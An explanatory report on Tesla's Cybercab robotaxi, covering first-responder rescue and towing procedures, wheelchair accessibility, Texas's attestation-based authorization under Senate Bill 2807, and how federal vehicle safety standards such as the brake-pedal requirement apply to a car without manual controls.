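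A stopped Cybercab may still be in self-driving mode, so Tesla's *Cybercab Rescue Sheet* starts with ways to keep it from moving. Emergency workers phone Tesla and ask staff to immobilize it. They "cage" the car by placing obstacles on every side where the cameras can see them, chock the wheels, and prop a door open. The car should stay in park while a door is open or an occupant's seat belt is unbuckled. If nobody at Tesla answers, the crew should set up the cage before touching the car.

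To disable the car completely, rescuers cut a whole section out of the "First Responder Loop", a low-voltage wire, so that the ends cannot touch again. This opens the switches that connect the large battery to the rest of the car.

The easiest place to cut is the loop under the hood, but crews may need Tesla's help to reach it. While the car has 48-volt power, support staff have to open the hood remotely, and an outside battery cannot be used to open it. If the remote command fails, Tesla sends a team. A fire crew in a hurry would do better to cut through the trim behind the right-hand seat, where there is a second loop.

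Rescue crews already know much of the rest from other electric cars. A battery fire may take 3,000 to 8,000 gallons of water to put out, and the battery can catch fire again later. In the Cybercab, the top of the battery case is the cabin floor, with no separate panel above it, so rescuers must not push down on it with their tools.

### Clearing the road

In 2023, a prototype car with no steering wheel left the road in Austin and hit a small electrical building. It belonged to Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. Because the car had no steering wheel, the emergency crew could not move it quickly and waited for a tow truck, according to Axios' *Complaints mount as robotaxis roll through Austin streets* (2023).

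Emergency workers can move a Cybercab a short distance once a Tesla employee grants them control. They must be in uniform and first show identification to the camera on the pillar behind the door. In early September, two passengers' Cybercabs arrived with a virtual joystick on the touchscreen, which seems to be the control these workers use. Apparently, swiping up or down drives the car forwards or backwards and swiping sideways steers it. There are separate buttons for stopping and the horn. Neither passenger could make the car move, according to Jalopnik's *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick* (2026). Both cars had apparently been near Tesla chargers, so employees may also use the joystick to position cars for charging.

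Hogan had doubted in June that anyone could drive precisely enough on a touchscreen to go faster than parking-lot speed. That speed would be enough to clear a junction, but the method requires a working screen, a car that can still drive and an answer from Tesla. Tesla also plans to sell the car to private buyers, and Hogan asked how they would move one with broken cameras. The procedure for emergency workers does not obviously cover that case.

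If the joystick can't be used, people can push the car. They need 48-volt power to put it in neutral. Pushing it when it is not in neutral can overheat the motor, because the turning wheels make the motor generate electricity. The parking brake comes on above 5 miles an hour. To change direction, someone turns the front tyres by hand, as Gizmodo's *First Responders May Have to Push Tesla’s Cybercabs* reported after the launch.

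Tow crews must keep all four wheels from turning, so Tesla recommends a flatbed truck. The crew unscrews the front licence plate, pulls out a tow strap from behind it and winches the car aboard. If the parking brake is stuck, the crew puts small wheeled skates under the tyres first.

The speed of this process matters most when the car is blocking an ambulance. Austin city officials have watched videos of a Waymo car blocking one during the response to a mass shooting on Sixth Street, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*. Waymo's cars have steering wheels, so a wheel does not always prevent a blockage, but it does give a person inside the car a familiar way to move it.

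MarketScale's *Tesla's Cybercab is live in Austin*, drawing on other reporting, says that the Austin Fire Department is worried a disabled Cybercab could block a street, and that firefighters trained on the touchscreen. A useful measure would be how long it takes to clear the lane after a crew's first call, including when the car has lost power or connection.

### Wheelchair users

At the September launch, Tesla promoted the Cybercab with a video about accessibility. A man approaches the car in a wheelchair, and a few shots later he is standing and lifting the chair into the trunk. The Autopian's *This Tweet About The Cybercab Makes Me Wonder* pointed out that many wheelchair users cannot do this. A wheelchair user who watched the video for the article asked how the Cybercab was more accessible than "any other normal car". MediaPost's *Tesla Launches Cybercab In Lowkey, Unstreamed Event*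 reported that viewers online raised the same objection, some of them angrily.

The Cybercab has features that could help some disabled passengers. Its controls have braille lettering, the app works with screen readers, and Tesla set the seats at about wheelchair height so that people can slide across more easily. The trunk holds a small folded wheelchair and up to 220 pounds. But passengers cannot ride seated in a wheelchair, and they may have to leave behind a powered chair that does not fold. A passenger who can move onto the seat alone may still be unable to load the chair, which a human taxi driver could do.

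The head of the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory agency, wrote to Musk on 3 June, before the launch, and asked him to develop self-driving vehicles that wheelchair users could enter. None of the self-driving companies that the agency had interviewed planned to build one, according to the *NCD letter to Elon Musk regarding barriers for people with disabilities* (2026). Part of the difficulty is technical, because with no driver to strap the wheelchair down, the vehicle needs a device that can secure chairs of many shapes and sizes by itself.

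In July, Tesla policy adviser India Herdman told the Washington, DC, city council that the company was developing a separate wheelchair-accessible autonomous vehicle in Texas. Electrek's *Tesla says it’s building a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi in Texas* noted she gave no date or details, and suggested she might have meant the Robovan, a large driverless van that Tesla showed alongside the Cybercab in 2024. For now, the accessibility page in Tesla's app refers people who need such a vehicle to other companies.

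## Tesla's Level 4 declaration under Texas law

Texas had few requirements for driverless car companies when Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in June 2025. The cars needed cameras and insurance and had to be able to follow traffic laws, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). That August, Tesla obtained the same kind of ride-hailing licence as Uber and Lyft, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla Secures Texas Rideshare Permit for Robotaxi Operation* (2025). The licence lets a company sell rides but does not classify its cars as autonomous, a local reporter explained in Texas Standard's *Tesla gets state permit to operate its robotaxi service in Texas*.

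Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, created the authorization that Tesla now holds from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). The bill took effect on 1 September 2025, but companies did not have to comply until 28 May 2026, because two state bodies first had to write rules and companies then had 90 days to prepare. Tesla's Level 4 declaration is part of this authorization, although the paperwork is less explicit than the word "declaration" suggests.

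### Who needs an authorization

Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, every automated vehicle must meet six conditions before it drives itself on a Texas street, whether or not it is used commercially. A company also needs an authorization to carry passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. Operating without one is a misdemeanour, and each day is a separate offence. People who use their own automated cars privately don't need an authorization, according to TxDMV's *Law Enforcement Support for Automated Vehicle Authorization Regulation* (2026), a handout for police.

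The bill defines a "human driver" as a person inside the car who controls at least part of the driving. TxDMV's *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), which contains the department's rules and its replies to public comments, confirms that a remote operator does not count. A safety monitor in a Cybercab probably does not count either, because the monitor cannot steer, so Tesla probably could not have avoided the requirement by putting an employee in the passenger seat.

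The summer road tests may not have required an authorization, because Tesla was not yet selling rides in the car. The City of Austin had asked the department whether companies need an authorization before testing, and the department replied that it depends on the facts. Tesla had its authorization before it announced the tests, so the answer made no practical difference.

### What a company attests

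The company or the manufacturer signs a statement that each vehicle:

- can obey Texas traffic and motor vehicle laws;
- has a recording device that the manufacturer installed;
- has an automated driving system that complies with federal law, including the federal safety standards;
- can reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stop, if the driving system fails;
- has a registration and title that satisfy Texas law;
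- has at least the liability insurance that the law requires for its type and use.

Only the safe stop condition was new in 2025. The other five were already in Texas law, but companies did not have to sign anything about them.

The federal item refers to the driving system, not the whole car, so Tesla could argue that a missing brake pedal does not make the statement false. But the item also mentions the federal safety standards, which mostly concern a vehicle's equipment, so a reading that ignores the rest of the car seems strained.

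The company must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan explains how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the car is operating, how to move and tow the car, and how to tell whether it is driving itself. The department's public list, *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), includes plans from Tesla and 15 other companies.

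### Where the Level 4 claim comes from

None of the six items mentions a level of automation. Level 4 appears only in the bill's definitions, including that of an "automated motor vehicle", so a company that lists a car as one implicitly claims that the car reaches Level 4 or Level 5. Quartz (2026), however, reported that companies must attest that their vehicles reach Level 4.

Beyond the signed statement, the department's rules require only the identification number, year, make and model of each car. Austin wanted applicants to disclose the SAE level as well, but TxDMV replied that it had no authority to require this. Tesla therefore made its Level 4 claim by putting its cars on a list reserved for such vehicles, and the rules did not require it to explain how it had reached that claim.

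### What Texas checks

The department checks whether an application meets the requirements and, under the bill, "shall approve" it if it does. Texas does not test or inspect the cars or review crash data as part of this procedure. The authorization is free and never expires.

One member of the public suggested that autonomous vehicles should have to pass a driving test, and the City of Dallas wanted companies to submit their crash history. The department answered that the legislature had not given it the power to require either. It keeps the state's title and registration records, so it can easily check the part of a company's statement that covers them. For the claims that matter most to passengers, such as whether the car can stop safely after a failure, it relies on the company's signed statement.

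### Tesla's first filing

TxDMV began accepting applications in April, according to its *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), so a company could hold an authorization weeks before it needed one. This probably explains why sources disagree about when Tesla got its authorization. Most news reports give 28 May, when the requirement became enforceable and the state's list drew public attention, but a TxDMV spokesperson told Axios that Tesla Robotaxi LLC, the subsidiary that runs the service, had held its authorization since 24 May.

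Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026), a private site that copies the state's records, gives a third date, 14 May. One of the two earlier dates may be a typing error. The 24th was a Sunday, which makes the 14th slightly more likely, but the application system is electronic and might issue approvals on any day. In either case, Tesla had its authorization before the deadline.

Tesla's filing covered 42 cars, all Model Ys, according to the Miami Herald. It did not yet include any Cybercabs. Tesla ranked fourth of the five companies, behind Waymo with 577 cars, Avride with 317 and Nuro with 47, and ahead of Amazon's Zoox with 35. Quartz and The Next Web agree on the figures they both give.

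These were the first official figures for Tesla's Texas fleet. They were far below the 500 robotaxis that Musk had promised in autumn 2025 for Austin alone by the end of that year. The Next Web placed all 42 cars in one city, but third-party tracking that Quartz cited put about 30 in Austin and the other 12 in Dallas and Houston.

### Two labels for similar software

Tesla had previously classed most of its cars as Level 2, so when it listed Model Ys in Texas as Level 4, The Next Web asked whether the same vehicles had different capabilities in different places.

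Two cars with almost the same software can have different SAE levels, because the level describes the job that a design leaves to people. Suppose two Model Ys in Austin run almost the same software. One has its owner behind the wheel. Tesla designed that system to rely on the owner to catch its mistakes, so it is Level 2 even if the owner has not had to touch the wheel for a month. The other is a Robotaxi with nobody in the front. Its design has to work without a person there, so the software must handle its own failures and bring the car to a safe stop. Tesla also chooses where the Robotaxi may drive and can take it out of service in a storm.

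Tesla North's *Tesla Just Certified Its Robotaxi as Level 4 Autonomous* reported that Tesla applies Level 4 only to its commercial fleet and still considers the software in customers' cars Level 2. The site attributed this position to unnamed company officials, so it is weak evidence of what Tesla thinks, but both labels can be correct under the SAE scheme.

This answers the charge that Tesla contradicted itself, but it leaves open whether the Robotaxi system is a Level 4 design. The system would be Level 3 if its design relied on remote staff to take over, and Tesla has not published enough about its remote operations for outsiders to tell whether it does.

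The Level 4 label also doesn't show that the car drives well. The Texas definition uses the word "capable", but it refers to SAE criteria that depend on the car's design rather than its performance. A car that crashed every hundred miles could still be Level 4. The statements about traffic law and safe stops are more useful for judging performance because they concern what the car can do, and a poor enough record on the road would be evidence against them.

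The Cybercab's classification is less puzzling. Nobody on board could take over the driving, so Tesla could hardly offer public rides in it under any label below Level 4.

### How 45 Cybercabs joined the list

An authorization holder adds cars through its online account. For a Cybercab, Tesla enters the same four details as for a Model Y, and the signed statement must also be true of the new car. Tesla does not need the department's approval to add a car, but it must report each addition within 30 days because the department treats it as a material change.

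Austin had asked TxDMV to make companies report when they remove a car's driver controls. TxDMV replied that the law did not expressly require companies to disclose this. The state's entry for the car reads "2026 Tesla Cybercab", which does not indicate that the car has no steering wheel.

Texas normally requires a ride-hailing car to have four doors, but the legislature had already waived this for automated vehicles in Senate Bill 2807. Without the waiver, the two-door Cybercab could not have joined the Robotaxi service, regardless of what Tesla declared about its software.

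By 1 September the list had 45 Cybercabs, and Platform Aeronaut had recorded no additions in the previous seven days. Tesla must therefore have listed them by about 25 August, more than a week before the first paid rides. The number then rose quickly, and in November Tesla overtook Waymo, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Tesla Model Y | Tesla Cybercab | Tesla total | Waymo total |
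|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 42 | 0 | 42 | 577 |
| 1 September | 269 | 45 | 314 | not given |
| 17 November | 734 | 773 | 1,507 | 1,321 |

On 26 November Tesla added another 285 Cybercabs to the list, bringing the total to 1,107. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that riders had logged only 518 of them. More may have been in service, since riders can log only the cars they see, but the gap suggests that the list is not a reliable count of working taxis. A listed car may be parked at the factory or waiting for a new city to open. The list can also omit new cars, because a company has 30 days to report them.

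### How Texas can suspend or revoke an authorization

The department can suspend an authorization immediately if the company fails to keep its documents up to date. It can also demand current documents at any time, including when it suspects a safety problem, and the company normally has five days to provide them. Once the company sends the documents, the department must promptly lift the suspension.

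A suspension for dangerous driving takes longer. The department must first determine that a vehicle is not in safe operational condition and that its operation has caused or is likely to cause serious bodily injury. Such injuries include those that create a substantial risk of death, permanent disfigurement or the lasting loss of a bodily function. The department then sends the company its evidence and allows a "reasonable period" to correct the problem. The bill does not specify the length of that period. The authorization stays in force if the company fixes the fault and explains how, for example by describing a software change.

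If the company does not make the repairs in the time allowed, the department issues a decision to suspend, revoke or restrict its authorization. The company has 10 days to ask for a review, and the department has another 10 to complete it. The penalty takes effect only when the decision becomes final, so the cars could keep carrying passengers for up to 20 days after the department first issues it, on top of the repair period. The company can then request a hearing before the State Office of Administrative Hearings. If the office does not hold the hearing within 60 days of the final determination, the authorization is automatically restored.

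When Dallas asked for a way to suspend companies quickly, the department pointed to its power to demand documents. That would work against a company that ignored the request, but it would be much less useful if a company with a dangerous car promptly sent complete paperwork.

The state can act against individual vehicles, so it could restrict the Cybercabs without restricting the Model Ys. TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced that anyone can submit a complaint online. Three months later, the state's record for Tesla showed no closed complaints, according to Platform Aeronaut, but there may have been complaints that the department had not yet resolved.

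### What Austin can and cannot do

A 2017 state law barred Austin from writing its own rules, according to the Austin Monitor. Senate Bill 2807 kept the ban, so the city tried to influence the state's rules. It asked for hands-on training for emergency crews before a company deploys its cars, a 24-hour contact for keeping robotaxis away from an emergency, and data on routes and collisions. It also wanted each car to display its permit number and a code linking to the emergency plan. The department declined all of these requests, saying they were outside its authority.

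The department made one change in response to the city, which had asked whether a company must report every car it adds. The amended rule makes clear that it must. Without the amendment, the public might have had a less reliable record of how many Cybercabs Tesla was putting into service.

Tesla trained Austin's emergency crews before the launch, although the state had not required it to. The crews needed training more than they had a year earlier, because they had no prior experience with the Cybercab. Before the Robotaxi service opened in 2025, a city official took some comfort in the fact that crews already knew the Model Y, Fortune (2025) reported.

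Austin police can look up whether a car has state authorization, and if it breaks a traffic law while driving itself, the ticket goes to the authorization holder. City staff can also send complaints to the state. Someone has reported to the city that a Robotaxi ran a flashing red light. If one did this at an empty intersection, an officer who saw it could write a ticket. But TxDMV is unlikely to act unless someone could show that the fault was likely to cause serious injury, which is difficult to do from a single event that hurt nobody.

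### Attestation or prior review

Part of the case for attestation is that companies are "in the best position to know" about the vehicles they operate, as TxDMV wrote when explaining why a company should justify any request for more time. A state examiner would also need a test, and there is no standardized way to measure how safe a driving system is. A pass could go out of date quickly, because Tesla can replace its software overnight, while a person's driving skills stay roughly the same from one day to the next. The state would then have to examine the car again or rely on an old result. A signed statement at least makes clear who is responsible. Carmakers, developers of self-driving trucks and Lyft all supported the Texas rules.

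Tesla knows the most about the Cybercab, but it also has the most to gain from a favourable answer. If its statement is wrong, the state may not find out until a car has hurt someone. Supporters of prior review can also argue that an examiner can be useful without a perfect test. An examiner could read Tesla's own test results and ask how a Cybercab finds the kerb after most of its cameras fail, and a poor answer would be a good reason to delay the launch.

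Texas could get some of this benefit without approving cars in advance. Much of what Austin and Dallas wanted was disclosure of the automation level, the operational design domain, the crash history and whether a car has driver controls. A company that is ready to carry passengers must already have this information, so providing it would take little effort, and the lack of a standard safety test is no reason to keep it from the public. The legislature would have to change the law first, because the department has concluded that it cannot ask for this information.

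California requires approval before a company can offer driverless rides. Tesla lacked the necessary permissions in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal, and its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area still had drivers supervising them in November, according to Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. By then Tesla had listed hundreds of Cybercabs in Texas. The contrast is good evidence that attestation lets a company expand faster, but it does not show which state made the better choice. Californians are going without a useful service if Tesla's software is safe enough, but if it is not, people in Texas are bearing the risk while the company finds out.

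## Federal safety standards that assume a human driver

Texas could add the Cybercab to its list without knowing whether the car had a brake pedal, but the federal brake standard requires one. Other federal standards require mirrors, switches that a driver can reach, or warning lights that a driver can see. Some of these rules are real obstacles for a car without manual controls, while others only appear to be, and the difference often depends on a few words in the regulation.

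### From a standard to a recall

NHTSA writes the standards under the 1966 Safety Act. The law's purpose is to reduce traffic accidents and the deaths and injuries they cause, according to the U.S. Code's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2023). More than 60 standards were in force when NHTSA (2020) issued a notice to carmakers on certifying unusual designs. Each standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms, so that whether a car passes depends on instrument measurements rather than an inspector's opinion.

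Most standards combine a performance requirement with a test procedure. In one test under Standard No. 208, on crash protection, a car carrying a belted dummy the size of an average man crashes at up to 35 miles an hour. The performance requirement limits the dummy's injuries, such as how far its chest may compress. The test procedure covers how the laboratory prepares the car and the dummy. Much of the argument about cars without a steering wheel depends on this distinction, which carmakers rarely need to think about when they design an ordinary car.

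The manufacturer then certifies the car and attaches the label. It does not have to run NHTSA's test first. It can rely on computer simulation, engineering analysis or a different test, as long as it takes reasonable care to establish that the car would meet the standard. NHTSA has said that a small company might not have to do as much as a large one, but Tesla is too large to benefit from this.

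NHTSA buys new cars that already carry the certification label and pays independent laboratories to test them. If a car fails, the agency usually asks the manufacturer to explain the result and why it certified the car. If the explanation does not persuade the agency, it pursues a recall, and most manufacturers agree to one at that point. If a manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can send a formal request and eventually order the recall.

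The law requires the car to comply with the standards and separately requires the manufacturer to use reasonable care in certifying that it does. A company that took reasonable care but wrongly certified its cars may avoid a fine, but it must still recall them and fix them free of charge. Careless certification can lead to civil penalties, and a company generally may not sell the cars or put them into service without a valid certificate.

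A car must meet the standards in force on the day it was built. If NHTSA drops the pedal requirement in 2027, the change will help Cybercabs built afterwards but will not by itself make one built in September 2026 compliant.

Tesla cannot avoid certification by keeping the cars and selling only rides, because the U.S. Code bans introducing a noncomplying vehicle into interstate commerce as well as selling it. NHTSA evidently reads "interstate commerce" broadly enough to cover a car built in Austin and driven only there, since its lawyers have said that a special exception is what allows manufacturers to drive noncomplying American-built cars on public roads.

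### A pedal in the rule and a pedal in the test

Google asked NHTSA how the standards would apply to a car with no steering wheel or brake pedal. In February 2016, the agency replied that a manufacturer could not certify a car to a standard unless NHTSA had a way to verify compliance, which in practice meant running its own test.

That answer created a problem for testing stability control, the system that brakes individual wheels to stop a car from spinning. Under Standard No. 126, a machine grips the steering wheel and turns it in a precise pattern, making the car swerve one way and then the other. The machine has nothing to grip in a car without a steering wheel, so under the 2016 letter Google would have needed an exemption or a rule change even if its car was perfectly stable.

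In December 2020 NHTSA withdrew that part of the letter because it had concluded that test procedures only describe how the agency measures performance and are not requirements. A manufacturer may therefore certify a car without a steering wheel to No. 126 if it has good evidence that the system keeps the car as stable as the standard requires. The evidence could come from a simulation or from a test in which a computer steers.

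NHTSA did not let manufacturers leave out devices that the standards themselves require, and it gave the brake pedal as an example. Section S5.3.1 of Standard No. 135 requires a foot control for the service brakes, which slow a car in normal driving. NHTSA wrote that a manufacturer could not certify a car without the pedal and would need either an exemption from S5.3.1 or a change to the rule. If the pedal were mentioned only in the test procedure, the manufacturer could leave it out.

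The notice also states that it "does not render any FMVSS inapplicable to ADS vehicles". That statement has become more important since NHTSA began investigating the Cybercab.

If NHTSA cannot run its normal test on a car, it can check compliance in other ways. It can ask for the manufacturer's evidence, repeat the manufacturer's own test, run the parts of the official test that still work, or visually inspect the car. A missing device, such as a pedal, is the easiest violation to find because inspectors can see it without running a test.

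NHTSA can also treat a dangerous feature as a safety defect, even when a car's novel design makes a standard's test impossible. Standard No. 302, on flammable interiors, calls for a sample of material 4 inches wide and 14 inches long where possible. NHTSA gave the hypothetical example of a car with no piece of trim large enough for the test frame. If the trim burst into flames at once, the agency could still pursue a recall.

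### Which standards cause trouble

In 2017 NHTSA began researching how its safety standards could apply to automated vehicles with unconventional designs, a project that eventually covered 81 standards. The table shows the standards most relevant to the Cybercab's missing controls. It separates devices that a standard requires, devices needed only for its test, and devices that it regulates only if the manufacturer fits them.

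| Standard | Required by the text | Assumed in the test | Applies only if fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135, brakes | Foot control, warning light in the driver's view | Force on the pedal | Ban on a switch that turns off antilock brakes |
| 111, rear view | Inside mirror, driver's-side mirror, rear-view image | Position of the driver's eyes | Warning text on convex mirrors |
| 108, lights | Lamps, turn-signal control, headlamp beam switch | None of note | Rules for daytime running lamps |
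| 101, controls and displays | Very little by itself | A belted driver's reach | Position, label and lighting of each listed control |
| 102, transmission | Gear display in the driver's view | None of note | None of note |
| 104, wipers and washers | Wipers and a washer | Position of the driver's eyes | None of note |
| 126, stability control | Stability system, warning light in the driver's view | Steering wheel turned by a machine | Rules for an "off" switch |

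Mirrors are nearly as difficult for Tesla as the pedal. Standard No. 111 requires a passenger car to have an inside mirror and an outside mirror on the driver's side. The Cybercab's cameras may well give its software a better rear view than any mirror gives a person, but the standard still requires mirrors. It also requires a camera image of the area behind a reversing car. To check the image, testers place cylinders on the ground and look at the screen from where a driver's eyes would be. Software doesn't need a screen, so a sensible test for a driverless car would measure whether it detects the cylinders. NHTSA plans to write requirements of this kind, according to *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), an article by the American law firm Sidley.

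Most of Standard No. 108 causes no problem, because people outside the car need its headlamps, brake lights and turn signals no matter who is driving. The requirements for the driver's switches are harder to apply. For example, a car must have a turn-signal control that cancels itself when the steering wheel turns back, and a Cybercab has no steering wheel. The software can switch the signal off at the end of a turn, which serves the same purpose but doesn't match the standard's wording.

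Standard No. 101 covers dozens of controls and displays, but it mostly applies only to those a car has. If a car has a horn control, for instance, the driver must be able to find and reach it. A manufacturer that leaves out a control doesn't have to label it under No. 101, although another standard may require the control. It is harder to decide who counts as the driver when the standard requires a display to be visible to the driver.

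The gear display raises the same question. Standard No. 102 requires the car to show the selected gear in view of the driver, so that nobody reverses by mistake. In its 2016 letter, NHTSA agreed to treat Google's driving system as the car's driver, and in 2020 it withdrew only what the letter said about testing. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the computer already has a record of the selected gear, and that this is as good as a display.

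NHTSA does not seem to accept that argument for the gear display. In *Modernization of FMVSS No. 102 To Accommodate ADS-Equipped Vehicles* (March 2026), it proposed an exception for cars without manual controls and predicted that, without one, their manufacturers would seek exemptions. They would have no reason to do so if the software's knowledge of the gear were enough. Fitting a display would solve the problem and would be easy in a car that already has a large touchscreen. The argument is even weaker for the brake pedal, which is designed to be pressed by a human foot.

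Congress has added a rule about shifting gears that NHTSA cannot repeal. Any car manufactured for sale after 1 September 2010 with an automatic transmission that includes a "park" position must have a system that "requires the service brake to be depressed" before the car can leave park. The rule aims to stop parked cars from rolling away. The U.S. Code mentions the brake but not a pedal, so a car whose computer applies the brakes before shifting might comply. However, a court could read "depressed" as implying a pedal, because the word doesn't naturally describe a computer applying the brakes.

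A manufacturer can fit wipers, a washer and a defroster to a car with no steering wheel, so the Cybercab's design doesn't prevent it from complying with No. 104, the wiper standard, or No. 103, the defroster standard. But the equipment may be pointless. NHTSA describes these systems as intended to give a view to "a person driving the vehicle". The Cybercab needs clean cameras, and several of them are nowhere near the windshield, so it could pass the wiper standard even if its fender cameras were covered in mud.

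Stability control is a little more complicated than NHTSA's 2020 example suggests. The definition in Standard No. 126 includes a means of monitoring the driver's steering inputs. The driving software's steering commands could count as those inputs if the software is the driver, but if only a human can be the driver, the definition would be an obstacle that no alternative test could remove. NHTSA's example makes sense only if the software can be the driver, which is good evidence that the agency would accept that interpretation.

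### A stop from 100 km/h

A car can brake well and still violate Standard No. 135. In the main test, a car travelling at 100 km/h (about 62 mph) with its brakes at a normal starting temperature must stop within 70 metres, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems*.

The average braking needed is the square of the speed in metres per second, divided by twice the stopping distance in metres. Stopping from 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) in 70 metres therefore takes 27.8² ÷ (2 × 70), or about 5.5 m/s², a little over half the acceleration of gravity. Passengers would feel a hard stop, but not an extraordinary one.

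For vehicles that cannot reach 100 km/h, the regulation limits the stopping distance in metres to 0.10V + 0.0060V², where V is the speed in km/h. At 100 km/h this gives 10 + 60, the same 70 metres. A car at that speed covers the first 10 metres in 0.36 seconds, which is a plausible allowance for the brakes to take hold. Stopping in the other 60 metres would then take a deceleration of about 6.4 m/s².

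The test track has enough grip for a car to brake at roughly 10 m/s², which would stop it in about 39 metres, well within the limit. The driver gets six attempts and has to succeed only once, though the car must pass both lightly loaded and at its full rated weight. It must also stay in a lane 3.5 metres wide and rotate no more than 15 degrees.

Nothing obvious would prevent a Cybercab from doing this. A computer can command full braking as well as a person can, and the car is light for an electric vehicle.

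But the test procedure also specifies how hard the driver may press the pedal. The printed figures are "≤65N" and "≤500N", which cannot be right, because any force below 65 newtons is also below 500. The first sign should presumably be "≥", for a permitted range of 65 to 500 newtons. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* mentions longstanding typographical errors in the standard's pedal-force figures, which NHTSA now proposes to correct. The upper limit is about 112 pounds of force, so a driver should not need exceptional strength to stop the car.

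Pedal force can't be measured in a Cybercab because the car has no brake pedal. Under NHTSA's 2020 reasoning, this alone would not prevent certification, because the force is part of the test. The same reasoning applies to stopping distance, which is defined as starting from the point where someone applies force to the brake control. Tesla could start measuring when the computer sends the braking command and explain why the result is equivalent.

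S5.3.1 requires a foot control as equipment, separately from the road test. A Cybercab that stopped in 45 metres on every attempt would beat the limit by 25 metres but still not comply, because it has no foot control. The standard was unchanged in the regulations as of 10 August 2026, three weeks before the first paid rides.

Other requirements in the standard depend on the car's design. A car with electrically powered service brakes, for example, must also make ten stops with the batteries that feed them nearly drained, and at least two of those stops must be within 70 metres. If the Cybercab has such brakes, the test would show whether they still work on weak batteries, but not what happens when the power fails completely.

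The 70 metres do not include the distance the car travels before the driver reacts to danger. At 100 km/h, a person who takes a second and a half to react travels about 42 metres before braking. The test does not measure reaction time, so software that reacts faster does not score better. Software that never notices a pedestrian can also pass, because a tester decides when the car should brake. Compliance with No. 135 would therefore show very little about how well the Cybercab drives.

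### What the 2022 rule settled

NHTSA solved one part of the problem in March 2022, when it published a rule that changed 13 standards on crashworthiness, or how well a vehicle protects people in a crash. The old standards used terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel", which the U.S. Department of Transportation said were not meaningful for a vehicle without driver controls.

In a Model Y, the driver's airbag sits in the steering wheel, but in a Cybercab the person on the left is a passenger with no wheel in front of them. Under the 2022 rule, such a car must still protect its occupants as well as a conventional one does. The rule also exempted vehicles designed to carry no people, such as delivery robots, from standards that protect occupants.

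NHTSA announced the change as the first occupant protection standards for vehicles without driving controls. The rule did not by itself permit companies to build such vehicles, because it left in place the crash avoidance standards that require a brake pedal and mirrors. Sidley notes that NHTSA still plans to address sun visors, which crashworthiness standards Nos. 201 and 208 cover and which passengers need less than drivers do.

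The rule's most lasting contribution may be its definition of "manually operated driving controls". These are controls that an occupant can use for "real-time, sustained, manual manipulation" of the car's steering or speed, even if nobody is using them. In its current proposals, NHTSA uses the definition to determine which cars could leave out the brake pedal or the gear display.

The Cybercab's touchscreen joystick makes this definition harder to apply. An emergency worker who sits in the car and steers it out of a junction is controlling its direction and speed by hand. If the joystick counts, the car has manual controls, and NHTSA maintains that any vehicle with them must still meet all existing requirements. Tesla would have good arguments that it doesn't count, since passengers apparently cannot use the joystick unless Tesla grants them control, and a few yards at walking pace may not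 be "sustained" driving. Those arguments would be much weaker for a joystick that anyone on board could use at any speed.

### Removing equipment after certification

The Safety Act does not allow a manufacturer to build and certify a car with a steering wheel and pedals and then remove them. The U.S. Code section on making safety devices inoperative bars manufacturers, dealers, rental companies and repair businesses from knowingly disabling equipment installed to meet a safety standard. The ban does not apply if the company reasonably believes that nobody will use the car in that condition, except for testing during maintenance or repair.

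If Tesla had certified one of its early test cars with the pedal in place, it could not legally remove the pedal and use the car as a taxi. The ban covers any part of a device, so disabling a pedal through software might also violate it.

The ban on selling noncomplying cars largely ends once a customer has bought the vehicle for their own use, but this section still bars a repair shop from removing the customer's brake pedal. It does not cover private owners, although state law may limit what they can do to their own cars.

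### Driving a noncomplying car to test it

Since December 2015 the Safety Act has had an exception that lets some manufacturers drive cars on public roads that do not meet the standards. Congress added it as section 30112(b)(10). A manufacturer can use it only if:

- it puts the vehicle on the road solely for testing or evaluation;
- it agrees not to sell the vehicle, or offer it for sale, when the testing ends;
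- it had already made and distributed certified vehicles in the United States before the exception became law on 4 December 2015;
- it had also given NHTSA its identification details by then, and had named an agent to receive legal papers if the rules required one.

The last two conditions favour established companies. A firm that sold its first certified car in 2020 cannot use the exception. Tesla had been selling certified cars for years by the end of 2015, so it probably qualifies.

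For manufacturers that qualify for the testing exception, the U.S. Code sets no limit on the number of test vehicles or the length of the tests, and does not require them to apply for approval. By comparison, most exemptions for vehicles on sale cover no more than 2,500 vehicles a year.

It is not clear whether Tesla relied on the exception for its tests in the summer of 2026. If the Cybercab complies with federal standards, as Tesla maintains, the company could certify it and test it like any other car, without the exception. The exception casts some doubt on Teslarati's explanation that Tesla put steering wheels and pedals in earlier Cybercabs to satisfy safety rules, because if Tesla qualified, federal standards would not have required them for a test. Tesla may have wanted them mainly so that a person could take over.

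Paid rides are harder to fit into the exception because it requires that the vehicle be used "solely" for testing, and a company that charges a fare is also running a business. Tesla could argue that the manufacturer promises not to sell the vehicle, and that a taxi company sells rides. It could also argue that a paid ride is a test because Tesla learns from every trip. But it would have to explain why the business purpose does not count. If learning from customers were enough, "solely" would exclude almost nothing, because every robotaxi company studies its trips.

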